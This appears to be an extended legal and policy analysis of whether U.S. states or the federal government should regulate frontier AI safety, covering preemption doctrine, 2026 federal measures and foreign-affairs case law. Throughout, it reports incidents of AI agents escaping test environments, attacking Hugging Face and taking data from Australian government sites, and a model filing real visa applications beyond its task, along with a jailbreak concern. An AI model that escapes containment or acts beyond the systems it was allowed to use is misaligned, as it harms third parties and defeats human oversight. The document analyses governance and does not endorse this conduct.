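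Bullock's argument is persuasive for audits but weaker for investigating escapes, because the main evidence is in the developer's own logs, which state investigators can subpoena without a security clearance. By the attorney general's account, California's investigators got OpenAI to admit to many more escapes than it had disclosed publicly. But before OpenAI had published its technical report, California's emergency officials decided that the Hugging Face attack was not reportable. Better-staffed officials might have waited for the report, although they would have had to apply the same narrow definition.

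Some of the federal expertise this argument relies on also does not exist yet. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* listed things that a proposed federal regime would need but that did not yet exist, including evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and a body of certified assessors. The institute warned that if Congress displaced state laws before these were ready, laws already in force would be lost with nothing to replace them. AEI's *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* similarly argues that federal agencies still lack a clear view of what the laboratories are about to produce.

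Bullock accepts the capacity premise but rejects the common conclusion that only the federal government should act. He was writing about the Great American AI Act, a draft House bill that would set up much of the federal regime he wants but would bar states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. He thought it the best federal framework proposed so far, but "net-negative as written" because of what it would do to the states. State legislatures have passed AI laws far more easily than Congress has. If Congress stopped them from regulating in exchange for one compromise, the country might be left with the rules of 2026 while the models became more dangerous. Bullock also thinks it would be foolish to assume that developing such a powerful technology will never cause local harm.

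The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* argues that Congress should preempt fairly narrow categories of state law, one after another over several years, as it learns which ones cause problems. On this approach, the federal government's greater capacity is a reason to give federal agencies the hardest work, but not a reason to stop a state from requiring a developer to publish its safety plan.

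### One training run and fifty legislatures

An AI company usually trains one frontier model for everyone, whereas a carmaker can sell different cars in different states. Frazier calls training a second model "a billion dollar undertaking" with uncertain results, and points out that a single run can last for months. Laboratories could not afford to train 50 models. If California changes how a company trains its model, it therefore also changes the model that people use in Ohio, and may delay or prevent their access to its benefits. Frazier believes states have no authority to do this to one another.

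The biggest obstacle to this argument is the Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). In 2018 California voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the in-state sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small to lie down, stand up or turn around in. California imports almost all of its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. Two farming groups estimated that compliance would raise production costs at the farm by 9.2%. They sued under the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine judges have inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce. It lets courts strike down some state laws that burden interstate trade even when Congress has passed nothing on the subject.

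The dormant Commerce Clause mainly forbids states to favour their own businesses. The producers in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* conceded that Proposition 12 treated Californian farmers the same as everyone else, so they argued instead that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce outside the state. No justice accepted this. Justice Neil Gorsuch explained that the older cases the producers relied on all involved protectionism, such as a New York law that kept out cheap milk from other states. He added that income taxes, environmental rules, libel laws and tort laws all influence what people do elsewhere, and that the producers' rule would cast doubt on many of them. Denning (2023) subtitled his commentary on the case "Extraterritoriality Is Dead, Long Live the Dormant Commerce Clause".

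Frazier replies that Proposition 12 is different because it did not make farmers change their whole production process or the nature of the product. The difference is smaller than he suggests. Processors cut up each pig and sell the parts in many places, and the producers said that tracing and separating the pork bound for California would require substantial new investment. Pork production is also hard to separate by state, and the Court still upheld the law.

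Some parts of the decision may help Frazier. The Court distinguished an earlier case about an Illinois law that directly regulated deals between people with no connection to Illinois. A state that tried to control a laboratory with no staff, servers or customers within its borders would face the same problem. The Court also distinguished a few old decisions about state rules on train lengths and truck mudflaps that had impeded the movement of goods across the country. "Pigs are not trucks or trains", Gorsuch wrote. A developer's lawyer could answer that a frontier model is more like a train because it has to operate everywhere at once, but would probably have to show that two states had made demands that no single model could meet.

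The producers' other theory came closer to succeeding. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Four justices thought the producers had not alleged a substantial burden, and five thought they had. According to National Review (2023), four of those five wanted a lower court to consider whether the burden was undue. The fifth, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, voted for California because she thought judges could not compare Proposition 12's costs with its moral benefits.

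A developer forced to train a second model could prove a much larger burden than 9.2%. A state law that dictated training methods could therefore be at serious risk of being struck down under *Pike*, although the state would be protecting human lives rather than the welfare of pigs. But the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois don't require a second model. They require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and Bullock describes their transparency provisions as substantially identical, so one document could largely satisfy all three. A developer must also follow its own plan, which may affect how it trains a model, but the developer writes the plan.

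The objection has more force against other kinds of state law. Bullock gives the example of child-safety rules for chatbots, some of which companies could realistically obey only by changing how they train the model. Even then, a company can usually train one model to meet the strictest rule, and needs a second only if the rules contradict each other. Companies can also adjust some online services according to the user's location. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* applies the pork decision to the internet. Adjusting by location doesn't help with a dangerous test, because the harm can happen before the model has any users.

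If the strictest rule usually prevails, the problem has more to do with democracy than engineering. Ball and Rozenshtein consider this the most fundamental objection to state regulation. California has most of the big laboratories, so its legislature could decide how much risk to accept for Americans who can't vote there. That is a real drawback, but a state that lets laboratories test carelessly also makes a decision for people elsewhere. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents took data from Australian government websites, though Australians had no vote on OpenAI's testing rules. If the harm crosses borders in both directions, Congress has a good reason to set a minimum standard, but that doesn't justify removing state rules before the standard exists.

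By June 2024, after a year of hearings and forums, a Senate working group had recommended $32 billion of research spending and better enforcement of existing laws, and had given little priority to regulating models. Ball and Rozenshtein read this as a possible decision by Congress not to regulate AI. Congress has since considered barring state AI laws but has not done so, and at least two attempts had failed before December 2025. By the same reasoning, those failures could be a choice to let the states continue regulating.

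### Safety and the rivalry with China

The White House made this argument in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a set of recommendations to Congress published in March 2026. The *Framework* calls for a single "minimally burdensome" national standard. It says states should have no power over how companies develop AI, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with important consequences for foreign policy and national security. States could still enforce general laws, including against AI developers, and would keep control of zoning and their own use of AI.

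The sentence about AI development makes two arguments. The first, that development is interstate, is much the weaker, because states regulate interstate business every day, and Proposition 12 survived even though the pork market is heavily interstate. The second, that development affects foreign policy and security, could matter more, because the Constitution does limit the states in those fields. But the White House did not explain which effects it meant, and a document of this kind has no legal force. The law firm ZwillGen's *White House AI Policy Framework* (2026) calls the proposal a large transfer of authority from the states to the federal government and says Congress is unlikely to accept it in full.

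Daniel Castro's *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong* argues that Washington should decide because federal policymakers consider security, economic competitiveness and American leadership, while states do not. A rule that looks tough to one state could be a disaster for the country if it let China move ahead. This argument makes sense for drastic measures. A state that ordered its AI laboratories to stop training for a year would be making a decision about the balance of power with very little information about China.

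The argument makes less sense for the laws states have actually enacted, because safety rules do not always slow a company down much. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, deny that making AI safer has to slow progress, and propose measures that they think would reduce risk with little effect on innovation. At RAND, Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats risk management as a core part of a competitive national strategy. SB 53's heaviest duties fall only on companies that can easily afford to have someone write a safety plan. Losing control of its agents may also delay a company more than containing them would have.

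The White House wanted few federal rules in place of the state ones. It asked Congress to rely on existing agencies and industry standards rather than create a new rulemaking body for AI. On frontier models and security, it asked only that the relevant agencies have the technical capacity to understand the models and plan for any concerns, including by consulting developers. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reads the document as suggesting that the administration wants Congress to ban state regulation of AI development and then not regulate it federally. If that reading is right, the White House was citing national security to remove state rules without giving any federal agency the job of preventing a loss of control.

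Castro would accept a period with no new federal law. He argues that as long as advocates of regulation can go to a friendly state legislature, they have no reason to compromise in Congress, and that preemption would force them to. But preemption would also remove the industry's main reason to compromise. Companies now want a federal law partly to avoid a collection of state ones, and once Congress had preempted those, they could put off agreeing to federal rules indefinitely.

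### Prevention and punishment

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argued in *AI raises the stakes for national security* (February 2026) that national security requires "prevention, not punishment after the fact". He wrote that states acting alone often have to rely on holding companies liable after harm has occurred, while prevention requires expertise and classified systems that only the federal government has. He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests advanced models before wide release.

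Lehane is right that damages are a poor answer to a catastrophe, but states also try to prevent accidents, for example through building codes and food inspections. His article mentions SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks.

Classified information matters more for some risks than others. An official judging whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon may need to know how nuclear weapons work, and the federal government classifies much of that. The failures before the Hugging Face attack were more ordinary, such as letting a test continue after an alarm. A state inspector could check whether a company has clear rules for stopping a test. Federal cyber experts would still be better at judging whether a closed environment could hold a model with unusual hacking ability.

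Lehane compares AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, for which federal agencies set national standards. In each of these fields, states still do part of the work. They license drivers, and injured patients can sue drug companies under state law, as the Vermont musician did in *Wyeth v. Levine*. Lehane himself wants "one rulebook with two clear roles", in which the federal government handles the most serious safety issues and states handle those closer to daily life.

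### From national importance to federal exclusivity

The five claims support a strong federal role. An advocate who argues that states may not act at all also needs a rule that makes the federal role exclusive, and the importance of the issue does not create one.

Frazier is unusual in holding that the Constitution's structure already settles the matter. Ball, Rozenshtein, Castro and the White House all ask Congress to preempt state laws, which would hardly be necessary if states had no power to pass them. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that favours business and limited government, supports preemption but acknowledges that it is hard to get the same result through lawsuits. A lawsuit can challenge only one law at a time, and the challenger has to prove that the law is unconstitutional. The foundation welcomed the administration's shift of focus to Congress. Without a federal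 statute, whether courts would bar states from legislating depends on doctrines about foreign affairs and federal supremacy, not on how serious the danger is.

The advocates also divide authority in slightly different places.

| Advocate | Federal responsibility | Left to the states |
|---|---|---|
| Frazier | Developing frontier models | Deceptive practices, state purchasing, disclosure in particular settings |
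| Ball and Rozenshtein | Licences and safety standards for models, and most liability for users' misconduct | Many rules on particular uses of AI |
| White House | AI development, and developers' responsibility for other people's unlawful acts | General laws, zoning, the state's own use of AI |
| Castro | How developers build AI | General laws on fraud and discrimination, uses in schools and policing |
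| Lehane | Safety of the most powerful systems | Consumer protection, civil rights, AI in schools and workplaces |

OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, which counts as development. Under any of these divisions, a state could not impose safety rules to prevent such an escape, but under most of them it could still sue the company afterwards for negligence or deception. States would then be limited to the after-the-fact punishment that Lehane considers inadequate, because Congress had barred them from trying prevention.

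Supporters of parallel state action see having several regulators as an advantage. In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, cites AI executives' own warnings, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. Weinberg argues that problems this large are too much for one legislature, especially one that has never passed a general internet privacy law. Under the slogan "Parallel beats serial", he wants Congress to set minimum standards on existential safety, national security and harm that crosses borders, and to let states go further.

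The record so far gives Weinberg's argument mixed support. New York and Illinois mostly copied California, including its narrow definition of a reportable incident, so there has been less of a patchwork than critics feared, but also less experimentation than Weinberg would like. Illinois's audits are the main exception. Congress has also benefited from the states' work. Bullock found that the Great American AI Act took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from California's SB 53.

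*Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) objected to a ban on state laws because Congress seemed unable to pass anything itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) took a middle position. It called national-security risks an obvious place for Congress to start, but thought state experiments with transparency might be valuable in the near term and universal preemption was probably unnecessary for the time being. Congress had passed no substitute for the state safety laws when California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Until it does, the practical alternative to state rules is mostly voluntary commitments and lawsuits.

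### Changes of position

Some advocates have since shifted their positions. Ball, who had criticised SB 1047, wrote in August 2025 that SB 53's drafters had shown respect for technical reality and some legislative restraint, though he still favoured federal preemption. His 2024 article with Rozenshtein addressed a bill that would have required developers to give assurances under oath that their models could not cause a catastrophe. Much of its criticism does not apply to a law about publishing plans and reporting incidents.

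OpenAI moved further six months after Lehane called for one national rulebook, when it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. The request is hard to reconcile with the idea that states can only punish, though it was not a complete reversal, because Lehane had already allowed for state laws that matched a national standard.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supported a 2025 proposal to suspend most state AI laws and put almost nothing in their place. By June 2026 he was offering federal audits and incident reports in return for preemption. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and his partner on the Great American AI Act, had favoured more oversight and now accepted limits on the states. She attributed her support to the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced in April.

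Mythos also changed the Trump administration's behaviour. Bullock recounts that officials had spent months dismissing security risks from AI and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to displace state laws. They then set up voluntary testing of frontier models under the National Security Agency, and in June 2026 they used export controls against an Anthropic model. An article from the Civitas Institute, a research centre at the University of Texas at Austin, objects that Congress's failure to legislate does not authorise the president to act in its place, and calls for a statute that makes vetting mandatory. Frazier likewise argues that Congress's silence does not authorise the states to act. If both are right, neither the president nor the states may set binding safety rules for frontier models until Congress legislates.

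## Which federal powers have been used on frontier AI

Congress had passed no frontier AI safety law by early December 2026, so federal officials relied on existing powers. They used national-security law to control who could use the most capable models, and consumer-protection law to investigate companies whose agents had escaped. Much of the remaining federal oversight was voluntary.

| Measure (2026) | Legal authority | Main concern | Whom it binds |
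|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | The president's control of federal agencies | Misuse, mainly for hacking | Federal agencies |
| Export order to Anthropic, 12 to 30 June | Export-control law | Misuse by foreign users | Anthropic |
| Talks with China, 25 September | The president's conduct of diplomacy | AI incidents | No company |
| White House accord, 29 September | None | Misuse and loss of control | Nobody in law |
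| Federal Trade Commission investigation, confirmed 30 September | Consumer-protection law | Safety incidents and company promises | Companies that receive its demands |
| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | The president's power to seek advice from officials | Misuse and loss of control | Nobody so far |
| Justice Department task force, 5 November | Federal criminal law | Misuse | Anyone who breaks those laws |

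### From safety to security

President Biden had already put loss of control under a national-security statute, the Defense Production Act. In an October 2023 order, he used the Act to make developers of the most capable models report their training runs and safety-test results to the government. The order's definition of those models covered several serious dangers, including "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no federal rule has replaced the reporting duty.

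Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023 and renamed them in 2025. In February 2025, British ministers renamed theirs the AI Security Institute and told its staff to focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not bias or freedom of speech. The institute still works on loss of control, and in July 2025 it started a fund for alignment research.

The American change went further. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its staff were to test models for risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, assess foreign rivals' systems, and protect American companies from burdensome regulation abroad. The center works through voluntary agreements and cannot stop a model's release. The newsletter Superintelligence reported in 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI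 had agreed to let the center test models before release. On the same day, Microsoft signed a deliberately broader agreement with the British institute.

### Testing by the National Security Agency

Trump gave the leading role in testing for cyber risks to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the text of Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

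1. Officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
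5. The developer and the government choose partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early and use it for defense.

Earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

Every step that involves a developer is voluntary. Trump also specified that this part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. He probably could not have imposed either on his own. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize steel mills to keep up production during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. The order did require federal agencies to improve the defense of their own computer systems.

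The NSA's tests measure what a model could do in the hands of an attacker. The definition of a covered model does not include a tendency to leave its test environment. The tests might still identify the models that most need containing, because hacking skill makes an escape more damaging. But the 30 days are counted back from a planned release, and OpenAI never planned to release the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The attack also came before the 60 days had run out.

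In the order, Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into a computer. That instruction assumes a person with a criminal purpose, and no such person was behind the July attack.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the voluntary framework deals with loss of control, because the government did not publish it. On 9 September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish it. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models.

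### The export order against Fable 5

Ten days after signing a voluntary programme, the administration used a compulsory power. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence for sending sensitive goods or technology abroad. Letting a foreigner see controlled technology inside the United States can also count as an export. Officials usually set licence requirements in published rules, but they can also tell a single company by letter that particular exports need a licence. In 2022 they used these "is-informed" letters to restrict Nvidia's sales of AI chips to China.

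On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department notified Anthropic of export controls on its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company needed a licence for any export, re-export or transfer within a country, including to any foreign person anywhere. This covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone, including Americans. A company that doesn't know its customers' citizenship would have had few other ways to comply.

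The government's concern was misuse. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said officials were worried about a possible jailbreak, a way of bypassing the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain hacking-related tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic thought the problem was narrow. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, the company also said it had received no specific details of the national-security concern.

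Commerce then allowed Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners. It ended the directive on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of export law because it targeted the mere use of a model. Biden's officials wrote a rule in January 2025 to control exports of some models' weights, but Trump's Commerce Department dropped it before companies had to comply. Using Fable 5 over the internet does not give anyone its weights. Since 2009 the department had generally held that letting foreigners use computing power remotely was not in itself an export. Anthropic might therefore have argued in court that Lutnick had gone beyond the act, but the order ended before any judge had to decide.

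The process drew as much criticism as the legal theory. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but asked, in a statement quoted in XPR Media's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Export law offers little of that, because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally makes agencies invite public comment on their rules and lets courts review their decisions. A company can still argue that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. A similar loss of procedural protection made Justice Harlan cautious in *Cole v. Young*, where a food inspector had been denied an appeal because his case was labeled a national-security matter.

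The order also fit the danger poorly. If Fable 5's safeguards were weak, an American criminal could have exploited them as easily as a foreign one, but the order did not target Americans. It would have done even less about a model's escape, which need not involve a foreign user. Export law might still cover some escapes, because sending controlled technology abroad is an export and civil penalties do not require proof of intent. If a model copied its weights to a server in another country and those weights needed an export licence, its developer could be liable. No official has publicly used the law this way.

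Most of Commerce's other export measures on AI have been about China. On 16 November, Commerce issued a rule to stop Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres in other countries, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A week later, the department restricted exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping supply China with advanced chips.

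### Talks with China

After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Axios reported the agreement on 25 September. Presidents can hold talks like these without the Senate's consent, and the announcement imposed no new legal duty on American companies.

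An incident channel could be more useful for loss of control than for ordinary espionage, because governments seldom admit to espionage. An escaped agent inside a foreign ministry's network would look like an attack by the country it came from. When OpenAI's agents took data from Australian government websites, officials in Australia, an ally, could simply ask what had happened. If the websites had been Chinese, China's government would have had to decide whether the U.S. government was responsible, and American officials might not have known the answer themselves. No U.S. state could set up such a channel, so this is one of the strongest examples of work that only the federal government can do.

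### The White House accord

Four days later, on 29 September, the administration turned to self-regulation. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump prefers the name "super intelligence" for AI and has told federal agencies to use it. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

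The signatories are to set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. The controls should cover both kinds of danger by monitoring hacking, biological and chemical risks, and by keeping AI systems from hacking or entering other systems unintentionally, as OpenAI's agents had done in July.

Trump called the safety accord he signed with six AI companies "morally binding". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it created no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

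The companies have since accepted some deadlines. At a White House meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal teams by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027, their board committees are to meet and the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls. They are also to announce by the end of 2026 how they will monitor models' alignment so that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. That wording comes closer to describing loss of control than anything in the June order. As in Illinois, the companies will still write the standards that their auditors check, but Illinois can at least fine a developer that skips an audit.

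A public promise can become enforceable even if nobody meant it to be. The Federal Trade Commission has brought deception cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy frameworks. If a signatory falsely tells customers that an independent auditor has checked its controls, federal or state officials could sue over the statement. The vaguer commitments would be much harder to enforce, because a company could plausibly claim that almost any monitoring satisfied them.

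### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force's members were to consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, and to advise the president within 120 days.

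The choice of an intelligence chief suggests a security body, but the vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, as well as Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk, which RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) lists as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The third area separates loss of control from threats in which a person uses AI to attack someone.

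The Force had a case to deal with almost at once. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in tests in May and August. Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that nobody processed them, that the department said its systems were never compromised, and that Anthropic reported the episode itself. The harm was trivial, but even the narrow definition of national security might have covered the episode, because the target was the department that conducts American foreign relations.

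Clayton discussed AI systems that hack government or private websites as a matter of corporate responsibility. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that on 16 October he talked to CNBC about state-sponsored espionage and the need to stay ahead of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The next day, in an interview covered in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, he said of AI systems that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." He also rejected the idea that an AI system's autonomy excuses its developer. California's attorney general made much the same argument a month later, without having to call the model a product. Clayton formerly chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, and has pointed to its methods and the Federal Reserve's as examples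 to follow for AI.

Force officials have sometimes spoken as if they had regulatory powers. They said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports their warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But according to press accounts, the Force's charter directs it to study whether the law should require companies to report breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. That study would be unnecessary if companies already had a legal duty to report them.

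Michael, a defense official, is designing the process for companies to report incidents. The day after he got the job, the NSA and two civilian agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's website, says that the Force has also urged federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report. If that is right, developers would have more reason to report, but state attorneys general and injured companies could still sue them.

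Representative Lori Trahan, the Democrat who worked on the Great American AI Act, criticised the Force for lacking a lasting strategy with authority from Congress. Her objection is hard to rebut, because a later president could abolish the Force as easily as Trump created it.

The Justice Department's role is closer to traditional security work. On 5 November it set up its own task force to target foreign states, international criminal organisations and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*. A company that merely failed to contain its AI agents is not an obvious target. On 2 December the NSA and two other cyber offices also focused on hostile actors, warning that criminals and American adversaries would acquire AI models capable of threatening encryption. They saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers'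 *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The federal government's only known legal investigation of developers over the escapes is a consumer-protection case. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed an inquiry into AI laboratories on 30 September, the day after the accord (Ruberry 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). By mid-October it had sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* and the commission confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, investigators want documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and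 plan to question the companies' top executives. If a company refuses to comply, the commission can ask a court to enforce the subpoena.

The Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The commission has long applied this to poor computer security. In 2015 a federal appeals court let its case against the hotel company Wyndham go ahead after hackers stole payment data belonging to hundreds of thousands of guests. Those guests were Wyndham's own customers, but most of the harm in July fell on another business. The commission would find deception easier to prove if OpenAI or Anthropic had told customers its testing was more secure than it was.

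The commission usually cannot collect a civil penalty for a company's first breach of the general ban, so California could fine OpenAI for conduct that would bring no fine in a federal case. The commission's main tool is an order, often a settlement lasting 20 years. It can require regular outside audits, and the company faces penalties for breaking it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating such an order. A similar order against OpenAI could turn the accord's voluntary audits into a legal duty. It would have to be specific, because in 2018 another appeals court threw out an order requiring the medical laboratory LabMD to overhaul its data security without specifying how.

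The investigation also helps the states argue that escapes fall within their authority. Every state has its own consumer-protection law, many of them modelled on the FTC Act, and state and federal officials often bring cases over the same conduct. If the FTC can treat an AI system's escape as an unfair practice, it is harder for federal lawyers to argue that escapes are only a matter of defense and diplomacy. They could reply that an escape can raise concerns about both consumer protection and national security, and that the government does not give up one power by using the other. The commission is also an awkward ally for the states, because in December 2025 Trump ordered it to explain when the FTC Act's ban on deception overrides state AI laws.

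## When state law must yield without an act of Congress

Congress has passed no AI safety law, so anyone challenging a state AI safety law in court has few arguments. Ordinary field preemption depends on what the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* calls a "pervasive scheme of federal regulation", and no such scheme exists for AI. Pork producers lost their dormant Commerce Clause challenge to a California law. A challenger can still argue that the state has intruded on foreign affairs or defense, which the Constitution gives to the federal government. Courts have accepted that argument in a handful of cases, and how a judge classifies loss of control matters more here than anywhere else in preemption law.

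### From alien registration to the Burma boycott

In 1939 Pennsylvania ordered most foreign adults in the state to register every year, pay a dollar, and carry an identity card that police could demand to see. A year later Congress passed its own registration law, which did not make anyone carry a card. The Supreme Court blocked Pennsylvania's law in *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941). Justice Hugo Black wrote that the federal government has "full and exclusive responsibility for the conduct of affairs with foreign sovereignties", and he worried that one state's treatment of foreigners could start a quarrel for the whole country. He held that Pennsylvania's law stood in the way of the federal statute, so the decision did not rest solely on that quoted language, which sounds as if it bars states from the subject altogether.

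In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), the Supreme Court struck down an Oregon law that let a foreigner inherit from an Oregon resident only if his own country let Americans inherit there and would not confiscate the money. Oregon had used the law to claim property left by a woman whose relatives lived in East Germany. The Justice Department told the Court that the law did not unduly interfere with U.S. diplomacy. Writing for the Court, Justice William O. Douglas objected that probate judges had used such laws to pass judgment on communist governments. *Zschernig* remains the only case in which the Court has displaced a state law on foreign-affairs grounds without identifying a federal act or policy that the law obstructed.

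Justice Harlan, who had written the opinion in the food inspector's case 12 years earlier, agreed with the result only because a 1923 treaty with Germany protected the heirs. He thought states could legislate in areas of "traditional competence", even if their laws had incidental effects abroad, as long as the federal government had not acted.

In 1996 Massachusetts discouraged its agencies from buying from companies that did business in Burma, then under military rule. Three months later Congress imposed its own sanctions and let the president tighten or lift them. All nine justices agreed in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) that the Massachusetts law had to give way, because it weakened the bargaining position Congress had given the president. Justice David Souter rejected the state's argument that it shared Congress's goal, writing that "the fact of a common end hardly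 neutralizes conflicting means".

### Garamendi and its footnote

*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is an uncomfortable precedent for California because the state lost a case over a law requiring companies to disclose information. The Nazi government had confiscated the value of many Jewish families' life insurance, and after the war insurers often refused to pay. In 1999 California required every insurer doing business in the state to disclose the details of all policies that it or any related company had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, or lose its licence.

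Meanwhile, President Clinton was negotiating with Germany. In July 2000 the two governments agreed that Germany and its companies would put 10 billion marks into a compensation foundation, and that the United States would tell its courts that the foundation should be the only place to bring such claims. Insurance claims would go to a voluntary international commission. Clinton's officials had already warned California that its law could wreck the arrangement, but the state's insurance commissioner announced that he would enforce the law to the fullest.

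The Court ruled against California 5–4. The agreements contained no clause displacing state law, according to the opinion FindLaw reprints, so Souter relied on the policy behind them. Presidents had consistently encouraged European insurers to pay and disclose voluntarily, while California was trying "to use an iron fist where the President has consistently chosen kid gloves". Souter added that any doubt would count against the state because its interest was weak. California called the law consumer protection, but it covered only policies sold in Europe at least 55 years earlier, which were of little use to a modern customer judging an insurer's reliability.

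In footnote 11 of the opinion, Souter suggested how the views of Douglas and Harlan might fit together. If a state takes a position on foreign policy with "no serious claim to be addressing a traditional state responsibility", its law might fall even if the federal government has done nothing on the subject. If the state is acting within its traditional responsibilities but affects foreign relations, a court might require a conflict with federal policy. How clear or serious that conflict must be would depend on the strength and traditional importance of the state's concern. Souter did not have to choose between these approaches, since California lost even under Harlan's.

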